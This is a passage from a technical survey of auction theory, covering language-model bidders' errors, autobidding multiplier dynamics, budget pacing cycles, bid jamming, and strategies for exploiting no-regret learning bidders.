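| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |

The auction does better than fixed assignment because a specialist can outbid the leading model on just the prompts where the leader is weak. The competitive-floor bound holds in this market but is conservative, guaranteeing only 79.9%.

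Markets with fewer models can lose more value. Trivedi and colleagues picked four groups of four models each, with almost the same achievable value but different levels of competition. The table shows losses in the adverse equilibrium.

| Models in the market | Runner-up's value below the best, on average | Winner's shading | Largest loss the bound allows | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four similar generalists | 7.7% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 0.4% |
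| Two generalists, two niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Four generalists with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 27.4% | 1.2% |
| One generalist, three niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 29.9% | 5.1% |

Misallocation requires bidders to shade by different amounts, and a lone strong model has more room to shade than its rivals. Heavy shading alone doesn't explain the losses. With two generalists and two niche models, winners shade by 22.3%, yet the market loses less than 1% of the value.

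The losses may also be small partly because the models' values are nearly independent once the prompt is known. Trivedi and colleagues prove that Jin and Lu's 86.5% guarantee holds approximately under this condition. In the data, the prompt explained 67% of the variation in a model's value on average, and adding a rival's value explained only another 5 percentage points. This fits near-independence but doesn't establish it, partly because the value estimates average over similar prompts, which makes the prompt look like a better predictor than it is.

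These results come from computed equilibria, so they don't test live bid revision. The software starts each model bidding its true value, then moves its bids a quarter of the way towards its best response each round. This averaging helps prevent cycles, and Trivedi and colleagues discard markets in which the bids clearly failed to settle. They acknowledge that agents still learning to bid could do considerably worse, or better, than the equilibrium results.

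The competitive-floor bound may also fail for learners. In its proof, a bidder raises only its lowest bids. A bidder with low swap regret has little to gain from this change, but a bidder with low ordinary regret might gain a lot. That is why prices could fall to 26% of the second-highest value in the earlier example of two equal bidders with no regret.

### How language models actually bid

A language model given the rules and asked for a bid may not compute an equilibrium or minimize regret. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; latest version September 2026) tested five models. Each auction had three bidders, all run by the same model, with values drawn evenly between $0 and $49. The prompt explained the rules and told the model to maximize its expected profit. The equilibrium first-price bid here is two-thirds of the bidder's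 value.

The table shows the average size of the error as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid, and its usual direction.

| Model | First-price error | Second-price error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6%, mostly too high | 8.7%, mostly too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1%, mostly too high | 9.7%, mostly too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1%, mostly too high | 3.0%, too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |
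| Llama-3-8B | 38.2%, mostly too low | 54.9%, mostly too low |

For comparison, Shah and colleagues estimate from published laboratory experiments that people's first-price bids are off by about 25% and are usually too high.

Feedback did not reduce GPT-4o's error. In a separate test, it played 15 rounds with access to the bids and profits from earlier rounds. Its average first-price error was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. Fifteen rounds is very few compared with the millions in the simulations of learning algorithms, but the lack of a trend suggests that the model kept bidding the same way instead of adapting to its rivals.

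*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found that GPT-4o bid between 0.82 and 0.88 times its value under first-price, second-price and third-price rules. In equilibrium, its bids would have ranged from two-thirds of its value under the first-price rule to twice its value under the third-price rule, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid.

The models' written plans help explain this. Zhu and colleagues collected a short plan with every bid that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B made in second-price auctions. The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in a first-price auction but gains nothing in a second-price one. When a plan included an amount, the bid almost always matched it, so most of the error was already in the plan.

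Zhu and colleagues chose these old models because they still made enough errors to study. In an additional test, more capable models bid close to their true values under the second-price rule, and GPT-5-mini had already bid almost exactly at equilibrium in first-price auctions. The tendency to leave a fixed margin is therefore a poor guide to how the best current models bid, but it could still matter in markets where they compete with cheap or older models.

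### What unequal habits would cost

Shah and colleagues never mixed models in one auction, so the cost of unequal habits has to come from a calculation.

Suppose one bidder bids two-thirds of its value, like GPT-5-mini, and its two rivals each bid 0.85 of theirs, like GPT-4o. Each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The first bidder loses to a lower-value rival whenever the higher of the two rival values is between 78% and 100% of its own. This happens in about 13% of auctions and wastes about 1.3% of the achievable value. The loss is small because a lower-value bidder can win only when its value is fairly close to the highest.

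The careful bidder has no reason to correct this misallocation, because bidding two-thirds of its value is still the most profitable choice against two rivals that bid 0.85 of theirs. The rivals would earn more by bidding a smaller fraction of their values, but GPT-4o showed no sign of learning to do so.

Losses can also be larger than the average in markets where the same bidders meet repeatedly with fixed values. If the careful bidder values every item at 10 and a rival values it at 8, their bids are 6.67 and 6.80. The rival wins every time, and a fifth of the value is lost. If the rival's value is 7, it bids 5.95, so the careful bidder wins and no value is lost.

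Second-price rules would not prevent such losses if models kept underbidding by different amounts. In second-price auctions run by Zhu and colleagues, where the average value was about $24.50, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid an average of $0.50 below its value and Gemma 3 27B bid $5.30 below. If one Gemma bidder faced two Claude bidders and each bid a constant percentage below its value, the auction would lose about 1.2% of the achievable value, similar to the loss in the first-price example.

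Two companies using the same model could shade their bids by different amounts if they prompt it differently. When Zhu and colleagues told the models to act as risk-averse bidders, the average error in second-price bids rose from $3.20 to $4.71. Telling them to consider what rivals might do also raised it, from $3.16 to $3.93.

Errors in estimating value could cause larger losses than unequal shading. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) notes that off-the-shelf language models estimate their own chances of success and their own costs poorly. Suppose one agent expects to answer a prompt correctly 90% of the time but succeeds 60% of the time, while another correctly expects 80%. If the reward is the same, costs are negligible and both shade their bids equally, the overconfident agent wins and a quarter of the achievable value is lost.

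Shah and colleagues found a related error, the winner's curse, in auctions where the item was worth the same to everyone but each bidder saw only a noisy estimate of its value. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win such an auction, so bidders should lower their bids to allow for this. GPT-4o did not lower its bids enough, and in first-price auctions its winners lost an average of $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. There was no misallocation because the item was worth the same whoever won, but among agents with different abilities the same optimism would send prompts to the wrong agent.

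Gemp and colleagues use small neural networks, rather than language models, to set bids. Each agent buys a partly finished task from the previous agent, works on it and sells it to the next. Each agent's network is trained separately to estimate what the task is worth and set how far below that value to bid. With one of the methods they tested, the network learns to bid a smaller share of value after each win and a larger share after each loss. The markets completed a high proportion of tasks at low cost while leaving the agents a profit. However, the completion rate doesn't measure what share of the achievable value the auctions delivered, so the experiments can't isolate losses from misallocation.

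They do show a case in which low prices themselves destroy value. When only one agent can carry out the next step, it bids the minimum, and the agent before it may earn too little to cover its costs. A low price in a single auction only moves money from the seller to the winner, but in a chain the seller has to do work before there is anything to sell, and the market collapses if the price doesn't cover the cost of that work.

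## Automated bidders with budgets and return targets

The guarantees in the previous section apply to bidders that maximize profit. Many advertisers instead give their software a budget or a target return and tell it to win as much value as it can within that limit. Whether first-price auctions work well for these value-maximizing bidders depends mostly on how finely the software controls its bids and whether budgets run out.

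### What the advertiser sets and what the software does

Aggarwal and colleagues describe software that maximizes clicks within a daily budget, as well as two newer products. In one, the advertiser sets the average price it will pay for a sale or sign-up. The other also accounts for how much each sale is worth. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 estimate that automated bidding handled more than 80% of online advertising traffic. One attraction of return targets, according to *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024), is that an advertiser can check its total spending against its total sales, but can't easily check whether software has maximized its profit.

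Suppose an advertiser will pay $40 per sale on average, and the software predicts that a click has a 5% chance of leading to a sale. At that target, the click is worth $2, and in this section a bidder's value always means this amount. The software then bids

bid = bid multiplier × value,

so a multiplier of 1.2 gives a bid of $2.40. The target requires only that total payments stay within total value. The software can therefore pay more than $2 for some clicks if it pays less for others.

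Paes Leme and colleagues give an example with four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder's value | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Highest rival bid | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |

In second-price auctions, a bidder that wins ties and uses a multiplier of 1 gets the first two items, worth 8, for 7. Raising the multiplier to 7/6 also wins the third item, so the bidder pays 15 for items worth 15. In first-price auctions, the bidder would pay 17.5 for the same items with that multiplier, so it has to stay at 1.

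The software finds its multiplier by feedback. Let U be the slack in the target, meaning the value won minus the payments. Paes Leme and colleagues model the adjustment as

dm/dt = U(m),

where the m on the right stands for the multipliers of all the bidders. The multiplier rises while there is slack and falls when the bidder is overpaying. Engineers use similar controllers to regulate heating systems.

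This rule meets the target on average even if the multiplier never settles. The multiplier changes at a rate equal to the slack, so the average slack over a period of length T is the net change in the multiplier divided by T. If the multiplier stays between 0 and 4, the average slack over 100 units of time is within 0.04 of zero. An advertiser that looks only at its average return might never notice that its bids are swinging.

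### Cycles when rivals set the price

Most of Paes Leme and colleagues' results concern second-price auctions, where rivals' multipliers determine what a bidder pays. They prove that with two bidders and many small items, bounded multipliers always settle.

However, the bidders can settle on an inefficient outcome. Suppose A values two items at 2 and 1, while B values them at 1 and 2. The best allocation gives each bidder its favorite, for a total value of 4. This allocation is an unstable equilibrium when both multipliers are 2. If A's multiplier is slightly higher, B pays more than A and has less slack, so the gap between their multipliers grows. The multipliers end up at 2 for A and 1 for B, and A wins both items for exactly the 3 they are worth to it. Prices are then steady, but the allocation yields a quarter less value than the best one.

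With three bidders, the multipliers can oscillate forever. The table shows the values in Paes Leme and colleagues' example.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose each item goes to the bidder that values it at 2. If A raises its multiplier, B pays more for item 2 and has to lower its own multiplier. Item 3 becomes cheaper, so C raises its multiplier, which makes item 1 more expensive for A. A then has to lower its multiplier, which leads B to raise its own, C to lower its own, and A to raise its multiplier again.

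In a simulation with random values, used to avoid ties, the multipliers approached the same repeating cycle from three different starting points. With fixed values, the swings cause no misallocation as long as no multiplier is more than twice another, because the bidder with the highest value still wins each item.

In further simulations, the multipliers also cycled in a ring of five bidders. In a ring of four, they settled, with high and low values alternating around the ring. With nine bidders in three linked rings, the multipliers swung without ever exactly repeating. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, showed that the same rule can be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference in starting multipliers grows until long-range prediction is impossible. They designed an elaborate market to imitate an electronic circuit known for chaos, and part of their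 evidence is numerical. If the software updates in steps, chaos can occur with only two bidders and two items, but only when the steps are large.

### Why a single multiplier is calmer in first-price auctions

A first-price bidder with one multiplier pays m times the value of everything it wins, so its slack is

U = (1 − m) × (value won).

The multiplier m falls when it is above 1, because the slack is then negative, and rises when it is below 1. Rivals can affect how much the bidder wins, and therefore how fast m moves, but not whether it rises or falls. All multipliers therefore approach 1, where each bidder bids its value and each item goes to the bidder who values it most.

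The winner also pays its full value, so an advertiser that wants a profit has to include that profit in its target. This gives advertisers a reason to misreport their targets, as the next section explains.

Paes Leme and colleagues prove this convergence for markets with many small items, where every bidder always wins something. With few items, a bidder's multiplier can get stuck. If A values the only item at 10 and has a multiplier of 0.5, while B values it at 8 and has a multiplier of 1, A bids 5 and loses to B's bid of 8. A's slack is then zero, so its multiplier never changes, and a fifth of the possible value is lost in every round.

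The size of the software's steps matters too. Each update multiplies the distance between m and 1 by

1 − (step size × value won).

If the step size times the value won is 0.5, the distance halves each time. If that product is above 2, the multiplier overshoots by more each time, as Ethereum's base fee can.

Paes Leme and colleagues also simulated auctions between first-price and second-price, in which the winner paid a weighted average of its own bid and the next-highest bid. The simulated market had two linked rings of three bidders. The multipliers kept moving when the winner's own bid had a weight below about 15%, but settled when the weight was higher. This threshold comes from a single simulated market, so it may differ in others.

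### How budgets bring instability back

Budgets can destabilize a first-price auction even when each bidder uses a single multiplier. In *Dynamics of bid optimization in online advertisement auctions*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) studied a rule under which an advertiser cuts its multiplier by a small percentage if it runs out of money before the end of the day. Otherwise it raises the multiplier by about the same percentage, up to a maximum of 1.

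In the example, two advertisers each have a daily budget of $500 and value 1,000 impressions at $1 each. The table uses steps of 1%.

| Day | A's bid | B's bid | Impressions A wins | Impressions B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.505 | $0.500 | 990 | 10 |
| 2 | $0.500 | $0.505 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | $0.505 | $0.500 | 990 | 10 |

A runs out of money just before the end of day 1, so it lowers its bid. B has money left, so it raises its bid and outbids A on day 2. Bids stay near 50 cents, and the seller earns about $505 a day although the advertisers have $1,000 to spend.

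Borgs and colleagues' remedy is to add a little randomness to the ranking. Before comparing the bids, the seller reduces each one by a random percentage, up to about 10% in their simulations. The winner still pays its original bid. Two nearly equal bids now win about half the impressions each, so an advertiser bidding 50 cents spends only about $250. Both advertisers keep raising their bids to about $1, where each spends its whole budget on 500 impressions. The bids then stay there, and revenue has roughly doubled. Randomness helps because a tiny raise no longer wins every impression, which is also why unpredictable quality scores helped in Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz's model of ad auctions.

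Borgs and colleagues prove that with this randomness and small enough steps, first-price bids always converge when there is one ad slot per keyword. Eventually, no advertiser runs out of money much before the end of the day, and each either spends nearly its whole budget or bids nearly its full value. Convergence can be slow, because with steps of 1%, a bid takes about 160 updates to rise from $0.20 to $1.

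In the two-advertiser example, no value is lost because the advertisers value the impressions equally. In a larger simulation with 20 advertisers and 10 keywords, without the added randomness, bids often changed order and the allocation was much less efficient on odd-numbered days than on even-numbered ones. Borgs and colleagues ran 150 random markets under first-price and second-price rules. Adding randomness raised revenue and efficiency in 79% to 97% of cases, but only by 1.5% to 5% on average.

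The two-advertiser example has a stable outcome, in which both bid $1 and share the impressions. This is a pacing equilibrium, meaning that everyone stays within budget and nobody with money left over bids below value. The cycle therefore came from how the advertisers adjusted their bids, not from the lack of an equilibrium. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) notes that the equilibrium multipliers are unique in first-price markets but need not be in second-price ones.

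When bidders maximize profit but have to use a single multiplier, a stable outcome may not exist. Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026) prove in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* that this can happen with only two bidders and two items.

Suppose A values both items at $1, while B values only the second, also at $1. If B bids 20 cents, A can win both items with a multiplier just above 0.2 and earn about $1.60. Once B bids more than 50 cents, A earns more by dropping its multiplier to zero and taking the first item for free. B then lowers its bid too, and A starts competing for the second item again. This is the same cycle as Overture's, with the first item in place of the second ad slot. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that when a stable set of multipliers exists, it achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

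### What bidders gain from separate bids, and what the market loses

Using a single multiplier is generally not a value-maximizing bidder's best strategy in first-price auctions. In the earlier four-item example, the bidder won only the first two items with a single multiplier. With a different multiplier for each item, it could bid 2, 5 and 8 on the first three and win them all for 15, exactly what they are worth to it.

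With separate bids, an item can also go to a bidder who values it less than another bidder does. Suppose A values item X at 10 and item Y at 4, while B values only Y, at 9.

| A's method | A's bid on X | A's bid on Y | Winner of Y | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | 10 | 4 | B | 19 |
| Separate bids | 0.01 | 9.01 | A | 14 |

With separate bids, A gets X for almost nothing and spends the savings on Y. It pays 9.02 for items worth 14, well within its target. B can't bid more than 9 without missing its own target, so neither bidder can do better. Prices are steady, but 26% of the achievable value is lost.

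The loss approaches half if Y is worth 10 to B and almost nothing to A. In *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World*, Deng and colleagues prove that it can never be larger in equilibrium if all bidders maximize value subject to return targets. The main idea is to consider each item from the point of view of the bidder that values it most:

- If rivals bid less than that value, the bidder could win the item by bidding its value. Bidding value on everything always meets the target, so in equilibrium each bidder must win at least as much value in total as it would get this way. These items together are therefore worth at most the total value won.
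- If a rival bids at least that value, the item sells for at least that much. Total payments can't exceed the total value won, so these items are also worth at most the total value won.

The best possible total is therefore at most twice the total value won.

The guarantee falls to about 45.7% when some bidders maximize profit instead. Profit-maximizers shade their bids, so a value-maximizer with money to spare can sometimes take their items for less than the items are worth to them. The exact figure is the minimum of

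(1 + t ln t) / (2 − t + t ln t)

for t between 0 and 1. The table compares the guarantees without budgets.

| Bidders | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| Value-maximizers with one multiplier each | 100% | 50% |
| Value-maximizers with separate bids | 50% | 50% |
| Value-maximizers and profit-maximizers | 45.7% | 50% |

The second-price figures assume that bidders avoid strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Without that assumption, there is no guarantee at all.

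The advantage of a single multiplier in first-price auctions can disappear when bidders also have budgets. Suppose an advertiser with a budget of $10 values ten identical impressions at $2 each, and a rival bids $1.50 on all of them. With a single multiplier, the advertiser either outbids the rival on all ten and pays at least $15, or stays within its budget and wins none. With separate bids, it could buy six. Aggarwal and colleagues report that with n bidders, the guarantee relative to the best allocation that doesn't split any item between bidders can fall to 1/n under a single multiplier, while it stays at 1/2 with separate bids.

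### When finer control makes everyone's market worse

Real bidding software usually falls between these extremes. It might use one multiplier for each ad exchange or type of page. *Autobidder's Dilemma* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2024) models this by dividing the market into slices and giving each bidder one multiplier per slice.

The effect appears when the example includes a third item, Z, worth 6 to A and nothing to B. A values Y at 4 but has to bid more than 9 to win it, which requires a multiplier of at least 2.25 on Y's slice. If A wins all three items, it gets a value of 20.

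| A's multipliers | Cost to A of winning all three | Winner of Y | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for X, Y and Z | 45 | B | 25 |
| One for X, one for Y and Z | 22.5 | B | 25 |
| One for each item | 9 | A | 20 |

When Y and Z share a multiplier, A can't afford to outbid B on Y because it would also have to overpay for Z. Separate multipliers let A outbid B on Y without overpaying for Z, so A gains 4 and B loses 9.

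The paper compares this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each advertiser does at least as well with finer control if its rivals' bids stay the same, but the market can do worse when everyone has it.

How much worse depends on how evenly the bidders' interests are spread within each slice. Deng and colleagues measure a slice's balance by the smallest share of its best possible value that any bidder would contribute. In the example, the slice with Y and Z would be worth 15 in the best allocation, 6 from A and 9 from B, so its balance is 40%. A slice with only Y has a balance of zero. They combine these figures into an index t for the whole market and prove that the guarantee is

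1 − t/2.

With at least two slices, t is between 0.4 and 1. The guarantee is therefore 80% if every slice is perfectly balanced and 50% if every auction is its own slice. Splitting a slice can raise t but never lower it. A market with one slice is fully efficient, so a single split can lower the guarantee from 100% to 80% or less. The theorem assumes that a bidder never bids below value in a slice unless it already wins every item there that it values most.

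The theory was meant to explain an earlier result in *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2023). That study simulated 100 markets, each with 100 advertisers and a million searches, and let the software use increasingly fine sets of multipliers. As the sets became finer, total welfare in first-price auctions fell to 0.22%, 0.55% and then 1.02% below its level with a single multiplier. Welfare here means value adjusted for return targets, minus an estimated cost to users of seeing the ads.

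The direction matches the theory, but the losses are tiny compared with the worst cases. Even with the finest multipliers, first-price auctions achieved 3.9% more welfare than generalized second-price auctions, which did better than VCG. All the data were synthetic, so the losses in real ad markets could be larger or smaller. The simulations also ran until bidders came close to their targets, so they provide little evidence about markets where bids keep swinging.

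### Guarantees for bids that never settle

Total value is hard to interpret when advertisers have budgets, because an advertiser with $10 may win items worth $1,000 to it. Researchers therefore use liquid welfare, which counts each advertiser's value only up to its budget.

Liquid welfare depends on the period over which it is measured. In one day of Borgs and colleagues' cycle, the leading advertiser wins impressions worth $990, but only $500 counts, because that is its daily budget. With the other advertiser's $10, the total is $510 out of a possible $1,000. Over two days, each advertiser has a budget of $1,000 and wins impressions worth $1,000, so liquid welfare reaches its maximum of $2,000.

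Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, analyze software that bids v/(1 + a), where v is the value and a is a number that it adjusts after each auction:

new a = a + step size × (payment − budget per auction),

or zero if the result would be negative. Suppose an advertiser has $100 for 1,000 auctions, or 10 cents per auction, and the step size is 0.1. If a is 1, the advertiser bids half its value. Paying 50 cents for an impression raises a to 1.04 and lowers later bids to 49% of value. Losing an auction lowers a to 0.99.

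If all bidders use this rule, they achieve at least half of the best possible liquid welfare on average over the whole run, whether or not their bids settle. This holds in both first-price and second-price auctions, even when values are correlated. Aggarwal and colleagues report a similar guarantee by Lucier and others for bidders with both budgets and return targets. They also cite Fikioris and Tardos, who let advertisers with budgets use different algorithms. If each advertiser does at least as well as it would have with the best single multiplier, the market achieves at least 41% of the best possible liquid welfare.

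Gaitonde and colleagues' rule also works reasonably well for the individual advertiser. If rivals' bids come from a stable distribution, the advertiser's regret compared with the best fixed multiplier grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T auctions. Cutting the bound on average regret per auction to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many auctions. In simulations based on data from Microsoft's Bing, regret grew more slowly than T^(3/5). At that rate, the same cut would take about 300 times as many auctions. Another learning method, Adam, had lower regret but also lower liquid welfare, which is another case of a method that helps individual advertisers while making the market less efficient.

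*Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) extends the 50% and 45.7% guarantees to simultaneous first-price auctions in which bidders have no regret but may never reach equilibrium. The results also cover items that are partial substitutes, as when a second ad shown to the same person is worth less than the first.

The guarantee also covers bidders that maximize value minus s times their payments, where s is 0 for a value-maximizer and 1 for a profit-maximizer. It stays at 50% as long as no bidder's s is above 0.79, then falls towards 45.7% as the highest s approaches 1.

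## Strategies for exploiting rivals and the auction's rules

The learning and pacing algorithms in the earlier sections adjust to rivals' bids but are not designed to influence them. A strategic bidder can accept a loss now to change how its rivals bid later, and an advertiser can gain by giving its own software false instructions. The companies that run the bidding tools and exchanges can use other strategies.

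### Raising a rival's costs

Bid jamming, described earlier as a cause of cycles at Baidu, works because each advertiser in a second-price ad auction pays the next bid below its own. Suppose A bids $10 a click for the top slot, and B, which values a click at $4, bids $4 and gets the second slot. If B raises its bid to $9.99, A's price rises from $4 to $9.99, while B still pays the third-highest bid. The seller gains immediately, but B gains only if the higher price later drives A out of the top slot or uses up A's budget.

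The tactic carries some risk for B. If A notices and lowers its bid to $9.50, B gets the top slot and pays $9.50 for clicks it values at $4.

Under first-price rules, B pays its own bid for the second slot, so the same raise costs B $5.99 per click and leaves A's price unchanged. With only one slot, a losing bid costs B nothing, but A still pays more only if it raises its own bid.

In *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search* (2007), Ganchev, Kulesza and colleagues found significantly more jamming in search advertising prices than they would expect if advertisers chose their bids independently. Their models also fitted the data much better once they removed the suspicious bids. This is field evidence of a pattern, but it doesn't reveal motives, because a bid just below the leader's can also come from an advertiser that has given up a bidding war.

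Jamming can be more profitable when the rival has a fixed budget. Suppose bidder A values each of 1,000 impressions at $1, bids $1 and has $500 to spend. Bidder B values them at $0.60, and A is B's only rival. Under second-price rules, A pays B's bid until A's money runs out, and B then buys the rest for almost nothing.

| B's bid | Impressions A wins | Impressions B wins | A's profit | B's profit | Value lost |
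|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 833 | 167 | $333 | $100 | 6.7% |
| $0.99 | 505 | 495 | $5 | $297 | 19.8% |

The seller collects A's $500 either way. B's higher bid makes the price collapse earlier in the day and sends many more impressions to the bidder that values them less. *Keyword Search Advertising and Limited Budgets* (Shin, 2015) showed in a model of second-price search auctions that advertisers may bid more than a click is worth to them to eliminate a budget-limited competitor sooner.

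Draining a rival's budget is riskier when the rival's software spreads that budget over the day. If A's software responds to the high price by cutting its bid to $0.70, B wins at $0.70 and loses 10 cents on each impression.

Draining is also possible in a first-price auction, but B has to pay for it up front. Suppose A starts by bidding just above $0.60, and B bids $0.80 until A's software learns to bid $0.81. If that takes 300 impressions, B loses 20 cents on each, or $60 in total. Afterwards A's $500 buys only 617 impressions a day instead of 833, and B's daily profit rises by about $130. B then pays nothing for its losing bids of $0.80, so the investment pays off as long as A keeps bidding high. No field study has shown that advertisers do this.

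### Steering a rival's learning algorithm

A patient player can exploit a rival that learns from past results, because such a rival is predictable. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, a player facing a no-regret learner can earn at least as much as it would if it announced a strategy in advance and the rival chose its best response.

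Suppose that in a repeated first-price auction, A values the item at 10 and uses a no-regret algorithm, while B values it at 8 and plans ahead. In ordinary competition, A would win at about 8 and B would earn nothing. B instead stays out of a little over 60% of the rounds and bids 4 in the others. If A bids almost nothing, it earns about 10 whenever B stays out, or a bit more than 6 per round on average. If A bids just above 4, it wins every round but earns slightly less than 6. A's algorithm therefore learns to bid almost nothing, and B wins nearly 40% of the rounds at a price of 4.

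| Average per round | Ordinary competition | B steers A |
|---|---|---|
| A's profit | 2 | 6 |
| B's profit | 0 | 1.6 |
| Seller's revenue | 8 | 1.6 |
| Total value | 10 | 9.2 |

A is better off than under ordinary competition, at the seller's expense. The price jumps between almost nothing and 4, and 8% of the value is lost. B does not have low regret, because a fixed bid just above zero would have beaten all of A's past bids. B does not make that bid because A would respond to it.

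Against some learners, a player can do even better by changing its behavior over time. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved this for mean-based algorithms, which rely on all past results. A small game outside auctions shows how this works. In each cell of its payoff table, the first number is the patient player's payoff and the second is the learner's.

| | Learner chooses Left | Learner chooses Middle | Learner chooses Right |
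|---|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Player chooses Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The player earns at most 0 with any fixed mixture of Up and Down. If Down is common enough to make Right profitable for the player, the learner prefers Middle.

But suppose the player chooses Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000. The learner first settles on Left, whose total reaches 100. After 100 rounds of Down, that total is back to zero and Right looks best. Middle would now be the better choice, but its total is −1,000 when the player switches to Down and takes 1,000 rounds to recover. The learner therefore stays with Right for about 900 rounds, and the player earns about 1,800.

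The learner has almost no ordinary regret, since no single action would have earned more than zero over the 2,000 rounds. Its swap regret is large, because it would have earned 900 more by switching to Middle in every round where it chose Right. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that low swap regret prevents this extra exploitation. The patient player can still earn what it could get by announcing a strategy in advance.

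A seller can steer a buyer's software in a similar way. Suppose a buyer values each item at 1, and the reserve price in a first-price auction is 0.60 for 1,000 rounds and then 0.30. By the time the reserve falls, bidding 0.60 has earned the buyer 400. Bidding 0.30 now earns 0.70 per round instead of 0.40, but its total takes about another 1,333 rounds to catch up. Until then, a mean-based buyer keeps bidding 0.60 and pays twice the reserve price. A buyer with a value of 0.50, who could not buy profitably before, starts bidding 0.30 almost immediately. The seller can charge the two buyers different prices without knowing their values.

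Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2018) showed in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that falling reserve prices are the seller's best strategy against mean-based buyers that never bid above their values. If the seller instead uses more unusual auction rules that lure these buyers into overbidding, it can take almost all of their value. For example, if a single buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is 0.50 and earns 0.25 on average. With the more unusual rules, the seller could earn close to 0.50, the buyer's average value, from a mean-based learner.

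Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) designed an algorithm to resist this in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*. It gradually adjusts its bid in the direction that would have raised its profit. In the reserve-price example, a buyer using this algorithm would start lowering its bid soon after the reserve fell, regardless of its past profits from bidding 0.60, because each slightly lower bid would still win and save money. The paper also reformulates the bidding problem so that gradual adjustments cannot get stuck at a poor bid.

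A seller provably can't earn more on average from this algorithm than the best possible auction would earn from buyers who understand the rules, which is 0.25 in the example with one buyer. This protection doesn't weaken the usual guarantee on regret. Regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T against arbitrary rivals, which is the best any algorithm can achieve, and only in proportion to log T when competition is stable. These results are all theoretical, so they don't show how often sellers or rivals exploit learning software in practice.

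### Misinforming one's own software

Kumar, Schneider and Sivan also proved that a buyer has almost nothing to gain by reporting a false value to their algorithm. This isn't obvious, because a false report changes how the buyer's software bids and therefore what rivals' software learns. Kolumbus and Nisan found that the incentive to misreport depends on the auction rule, in the opposite way from what textbook theory suggests.

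Suppose two users report values of 1 and 0.50 to software that uses multiplicative weights. Under second-price rules, the first user's software eventually bids above 0.50 in almost every round. The second user's software then loses no matter what it bids. Bids of 0.10 and 0.50 both earn nothing, so the algorithm does not learn to favor the higher one. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the loser's bids end up spread over the whole range from 0 to 0.50, while the winner's bids are spread evenly from 0.50 to 1. The winner therefore pays less than 0.50 on average.

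This makes exaggeration profitable. A user whose true value is 0.40 always loses to a rival whose value is 0.50 if it reports honestly. If it reports a value of 1, it always wins, and in the simulations it paid less than 0.40 on average. The rival and the seller are worse off, and the item goes to a user who values it a fifth less than the rival does.

In a first-price auction, the losing software can't drift so far down. If it starts bidding 0.10, the winner's software learns that it can win with lower bids. The loser can then profit from a bid between the winner's new bid and 0.50, which pushes bids back up. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based bidders converge, the higher reported value wins and pays about the lower one, so their users effectively face a second-price auction. The user with a value of 0.40 would win by reporting 1, but would pay about 0.50 and lose about 0.10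 each round. Reporting too low can only give up profitable wins.

The proof covers one item and two bidders with fixed values, and it assumes convergence, which an earlier counterexample showed can fail. The second-price result also depends on how learning starts. In the work of Feng and colleagues, second-price bidders learn to bid their values when the software first bids at random for long enough. Kolumbus and Nisan expect smaller second-price losses in real markets, which have more advertisers with varying values.

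First-price rules no longer protect against strategic misreporting when there is more than one ad slot. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated bidding programs for two users with equal values competing for two slots, the top one getting twice as many clicks. The bids never settled. The programs usually bid nearly the same amount, but one occasionally dropped close to zero. When the users chose strategically what values to report to their programs, one exaggerated as much as possible and the other reported somewhat less than its true value. The seller then received only about a quarter of what it earned when both reported truthfully. No value was lost because the users valued clicks equally. Kolumbus and Nisan derived this outcome from formulas that closely match their simulations but that they did not fully prove.

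#### False budgets and return targets

The software in these examples shades bids on the user's behalf. Software that follows a return target with a single multiplier doesn't, so in a first-price auction an advertiser that wants a profit has to shade what it reports to the software. One that earns $2 from each click might report a limit of $1.50. Different advertisers may shade their reports by different amounts, which again risks misallocation.

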